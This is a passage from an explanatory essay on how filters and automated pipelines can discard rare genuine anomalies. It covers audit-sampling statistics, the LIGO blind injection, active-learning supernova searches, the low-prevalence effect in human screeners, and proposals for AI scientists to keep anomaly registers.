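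The ozone software's flag counts had this weakness because they combined all latitudes. A count by region would also have revealed the problem with the COADS rule during the 1982–83 El Niño.

Deciding which rates need an explanation takes a little statistics. If a region supplies $n$ readings and the usual discard rate is $r$, the number of discards varies by chance by about

$$\sqrt{n\,r\,(1-r)}$$

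With 1,000 readings and a 1% discard rate, we would expect ten discards, give or take three, so 40 would be remarkable. Real faults make the count vary more than this because a broken station sends only bad readings, so it is safer to also compare each region's count with its own past counts.

This design takes the least extra work, because the software already makes each decision and only needs to add them up. But if 10,000 combinations of place and hour each have a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing the threshold in a day, people will have to check about ten false alarms a day. A high rate also doesn't show whether the cause is a real event or a fault. NASA's team first suspected a fault in the satellite, and misplaced decimal points in a country's data would cause the same jump.

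Discard counts cannot reveal a single rare event, because it adds only one to a total that normally varies by more than that. They also miss what a denoiser alters or a language model omits, because neither produces discarded items to count. The nearest equivalent would be to report how much the software changed each part of an image, or how many documents are not reflected in a summary.

### Compare with a source that makes different mistakes

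In the ozone, storm and gravitational-wave cases, a measurement that had not gone through the filter settled the matter. King also stresses independence and warns that several laboratories can reproduce the same artefact if they share a software defect.

The second source can be stored data from the same instrument. ZTF's alert system subtracts a reference image of the sky from each new image and reports what has changed. If a supernova was already shining when ZTF took the reference image, the subtraction removes some of its light. Aleo and colleagues avoided this problem by searching ZTF's stored light curves, which record the brightness of each object over time. They simulated the light curves of exploding stars and of stars torn apart by black holes, chose seven bright examples, and searched 990,220 real objects for the 15 most similar to each.

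That gave the team 89 objects to inspect. Eighteen were transients, objects that brighten for a limited time, and nobody had reported 11 of those. Three of the 11 were already shining when ZTF took the reference image, which may be why people overlooked them. Another three had never appeared in ZTF's alerts, and the team could not establish why. The team estimated that 100 objects picked at random would have contained less than one supernova.

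A second source costs money and creates disagreements that somebody has to resolve. This can go badly wrong, as it did with the South Pole station's false value of 300 Dobson units. King suggests experiments to locate the fault, such as measuring a sample whose value is known or repeating the measurement on different equipment. Until the fault is found, a disagreement is a reason to examine both readings, because discarding one source's reading whenever the other disagrees adds another way to lose a real event.

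### Inspect a random sample of the discards

If no second source exists, people can draw an audit sample and look at what the filter threw away. The calculation resembles the one for erased lesions: when a fraction $p$ of the discards are true anomalies, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one discard in 10,000 is a true anomaly, checking 1,000 discards gives auditors only about a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 checks, which is 500 hours of work at a minute each. If all 30,000 turn out to be errors, the auditors can be fairly confident that true anomalies make up less than one in 10,000 of the discards. But if the filter has discarded ten million items, nearly 1,000 of them could still be true anomalies.

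Auditors need far fewer checks to find a discarded true anomaly if they sample the doubtful cases more heavily. Suppose half of the true anomalies lie among the 1% of discards that only just failed the test. The rate there is one in 200, so 600 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. The rainfall study took roughly this approach, drawing ten values from each band of extremeness. Auditors still need to check some of the other 99% at random, because the strangest events are likely to lie far past the threshold.

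Could software do the audit without anyone looking at individual items? Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, studied a related problem. Given one set of data known to be normal and another that may contain anomalies, they asked when a statistical test can confirm that any are present. They ran more than three million tests on simulated data, using five detection algorithms. To have an even chance of success, the number of items $N$ had to satisfy

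$$N \ge \frac{\alpha}{\nu^2}$$

where $\nu$ is the share of anomalies and $\alpha$ depends on the algorithm, from about 2 for the best to about 30 for the worst.

Roughly, the square arises because the number of anomalies, $\nu N$, grows in proportion to $N$, while the random variation in a total over $N$ items grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The anomalies stand out once $\nu N$ is some multiple of $\sqrt{N}$, so $N$ must be some multiple of $1/\nu^2$. At one anomaly in 10,000, even an optimistic $\alpha$ of 1 requires 100 million items.

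A person needs far fewer examples because an inspector who recognises a true anomaly has proved that one exists, whereas the test relies on a slight shift in the scores. The formula describes the methods and simulated data that Klüttermann and Müller tried, and may not hold for others. If an anomaly lies far outside anything normal, one example is enough. The test also needs a normal set free of anomalies, but ozone values of about 200 units had appeared over Antarctica since 1970 and would have been in that set.

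Better methods can lower the requirement. *AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) first trains a network to compress each item into a few numbers that keep known classes apart, because tests that compare datasets quickly lose power when the data have many dimensions. A second program then looks for any region where the new data differ from the reference set and calculates how often chance would produce such a difference. It can detect a small cluster of individually unremarkable items, but it would still miss a lone event.

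### Plant an event and see whether anyone reports it

Researchers can run an injection test without waiting for a rare event. The best-known example took place before LIGO had detected any real gravitational wave. According to LIGO, the analysts agreed that, for the observing run from July 2009 to October 2010, a few colleagues could secretly add one or more signals to the data, or none at all. A record of what they had done would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete.

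On 16 September 2010, LIGO detected a signal that noise would produce less than once in 7,000 years. The team, who nicknamed it the Big Dog, sent alerts to four robotic telescopes and the Swift satellite, which all took images, and wrote a paper reporting a discovery. LIGO's managers revealed on 14 March 2011 that the signal was fake, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

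The test covered human judgement as well as software. According to slides from LIGO (2017), some people were already thinking of a Nobel Prize while others wanted to dismiss the event as a probable fake and go to bed. Nobody knew whether the event was real, so both groups had reason to doubt themselves. The test also checked the route from the detectors to the telescopes, which software tests on stored data leave out.

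However, a single success is very weak evidence of how many signals the searches miss, because searches that missed 95% of such signals would still find one injection in 20. GWOSC's official list, *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, contains only six blind injections and tests of the procedure for the whole run. Measuring a miss rate requires hundreds of ordinary simulated signals, as in GstLAL's tests.

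Blind tests also take a lot of work. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, a member of the team remembers working harder than ever without knowing whether the whole thing was a joke. And once people expect drills, they have a new reason to dismiss a real event.

Airports routinely run a version of the test. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the weapon was artificial. Each test takes seconds, so an airport can run enough of them to measure how often screeners miss the inserted weapons.

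These tests are all limited to what someone thought to inject. Rogers, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System*, prepared for the Rubin Observatory's asteroid data by inventing three kinds of anomaly. One kind had an orbit and colour unlike those of its neighbours, another formed a new family of asteroids, and the third lay at the edge of a known family. The third is the hardest to detect, so a program that finds every example of the first may still miss many of the third. Rogers and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on labelled anomalies can miss whole classes that were absent from its training data.

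Artificial events must also be realistic. Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration*, note that the value of adding fake objects to real images depends on how realistic the fakes are, and that rare phenomena are particularly difficult because there are few examples to learn from. Bright-Thonney and colleagues made their tests somewhat harder by leaving one class out of the network's training each time. In the gravitational-wave data, for example, they injected bursts of a type the network had never seen. This is closer to a real surprise, although the researchers still chose the bursts.

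### Let an expert steer the search

Inspecting discards at random wastes nearly all of an expert's time. The SNAD team, a group of astronomers and software developers, instead uses a program that picks out the most unusual objects for an expert to review and learns from the expert's answers. In *Supernova search with active learning in ZTF DR3* (2022), Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues applied this method to 26.5 million ZTF light curves from 2018.

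The researchers described each light curve by 42 features, such as how much the brightness varied. The program then built an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. Each tree splits the data repeatedly, and an unusual object ends up alone after fewer splits than an ordinary one. An expert looked at the object with the highest anomaly score and said whether it resembled a supernova. If the answer was no, the program changed the weights of the trees' branches, recalculated the scores and offered the next object. The experts examined 30 objects in each of 70 patches of sky, or 2,100 in all.

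They found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, of which 57 were new to the official register of such discoveries. Fifteen of the 57 had never appeared in ZTF's alerts. These were faint, but no fainter than some objects the alert system had caught. The other 42, nearly three quarters of the new candidates, had appeared in the alerts but nobody had picked them out, so a better detector would not have helped.

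The search may also favour rarer kinds of supernova. Among the objects whose type astronomers had confirmed, seven (21%) belonged to rare classes, compared with about 10% of all ZTF's confirmed supernovae from the same period. With only seven objects, chance could explain much of the difference.

The main drawback is the expert time required. About one proposal in 20 looked like a supernova. The experts found none in half of the patches, including all three with more than a million objects, where 30 answers may have been too few for the program to learn from. In an earlier SNAD study without this kind of feedback, 68% of the outliers were artefacts, according to the team's overview (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026, in *SNAD*). The team later trained a classifier to recognise artefacts and gave its score to the search program as one more feature. This reduced the number of artefacts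 without excluding anything automatically, which seems wise because a strange new kind of object might well look like an artefact.

The expert's answers also become a new prior. In the supernova search, "no" meant anything other than a supernova, so the program learned to hide other oddities. The team still noticed some, including flares on red dwarf stars. They acknowledge in their overview that what counts as an anomaly depends on the person. For example, they say a supernova specialist may overlook something in a pulsating star that another astronomer would spot immediately.

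Users of Astronomaly, another such program, score how interesting each object is. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes the program's best find, a lopsided ring of radio emission called SAURON. The ring resembles no known source and may be the remnant of a merger between two supermassive black holes.

Lochner acknowledges that the features determine which anomalies a program can find. Astronomaly's first set described the shapes of galaxies, so it could not have detected one with a normal shape and a bizarre colour. Features from deep neural networks cover more, but they place odd galaxies close to similar ordinary ones, so a search for outliers misses them. In another project, researchers trained a network to predict the next point of a light curve and meant to flag any object that it predicted badly, but the network was flexible enough to fit almost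 anything. Aubourg and colleagues describe the same failure in generative models, which can rate an atypical signal as highly typical.

A newer version, Astronomaly: Protege, learns what the user finds interesting directly from their scores instead of looking for outliers. Lochner reports that it works well with deep features. That solves the technical problem, but it relies even more on the user's taste.

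### People overlook rare things too

All the designs so far end with a person looking at something, and people are worse at finding what they seldom see. In a 2005 laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation that people come to demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one.

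Very rare targets are hard to study in a laboratory because, if only one image in 1,000 contains a target, each data point takes a long day to collect. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) instead used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game. Detection fell steadily as the logarithm of a target's frequency fell, and it was very low for the rarest items. Players of a phone game have less at stake than radiologists, so the exact rates may not apply to radiologists.

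Fleck and Mitroff (2007) are more optimistic in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. People in their experiment often missed rare targets because they answered too fast, and they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last response. Every review tool should have an "undo" button, since it takes almost no effort to add. However, it only helps people who realise straight away that they have seen something, not those who stopped looking too early.

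For an audit, this means that the formula above is too hopeful. If inspectors recognise a true anomaly with probability $d$, the chance of finding at least one becomes

$$1-(1-p\,d)^n$$

If $d$ is one half, the number of checks needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000. Because $d$ falls as anomalies get rarer, auditing the rarest events takes more checks than their rarity alone would suggest.

Adding known anomalies to the sample helps by making targets more common and providing a way to measure $d$. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, occasional test images with feedback reduced misses. But when people searched for two rare letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the test images. Planted knives may therefore do little to help a screener notice anything other than a knife.

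False alarms use up attention that rare true events need. The Rubin Observatory expects about ten million alerts a night. If software passed on only one in 1,000, people would have 10,000 to look at each night, which would take more than 80 hours at half a minute each.

### Proposals for AI scientists

If people can't examine every observation, AI systems will have to examine more of them, and several proposals from 2026 try to keep these systems from discarding surprising ones. King's proposal, the most specific, is that an AI scientist should keep an anomaly register, a list of unexplained observations, each linked to the theory it contradicts. One entry may mean nothing, but similar entries from independent experiments could justify a new line of research. Someone would have to maintain the list, and if it resembled SNAD's first outliers, about two thirds of the entries would be artefacts.

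*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing an AI scientist's full reasoning, intermediate data and code, at least temporarily, so that others can search them for mistakes. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) have built a similar system, described in *DiscoveryAgent*. It saves its records at checkpoints, and separate audit agents trace claims back through the records and rerun analyses. Scientists who worked with these agents found 14 times as many valid errors in analyses as scientists who checked by hand. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents also help scientists notice when an analysis has explained away a real oddity.

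The closest test used false results. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game in which an AI agent proposes studies, receives results and draws conclusions. Some results were plausible fakes that contradicted the paper, and an agent passed if it immediately asked to repeat the study. When Cui showed models the fakes on their own and asked whether they were valid, many did no better than guessing. In the game, the share they caught could be even lower. All the models date from 2025.

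Cui concludes that long tasks weaken a model's judgement. The evidence for that is mixed, because the agents hardly ever asked to repeat a genuine study. An agent that catches 30% of the fakes and almost never doubts a real result is doing better than guessing. The agents' weakness was trusting whatever result they received. Such an agent wouldn't delete a true anomaly, but it wouldn't recognise it as strange either, so the anomaly wouldn't be entered in the register.

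Cui suggests having different agents propose and check, as Queen and colleagues do. How much this helps depends on how independent the checker is, and even models from different families share many of their errors.

*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) would limit AI to a supporting role in judging whether an object from outside the solar system might be artificial. AI would detect outliers, compare them with known classes, rank them and explain the ranking, while people decided what an object was and whether to announce it. This division of labour is sensible, but the ranking still filters what people see. If they read only the top 100 entries each night, they would miss an object ranked 5,000th. They could reserve five of the 100 places for objects picked at random, but at that rate the 30,000 checks for a one-in-10,000 event would take more than 16 years.
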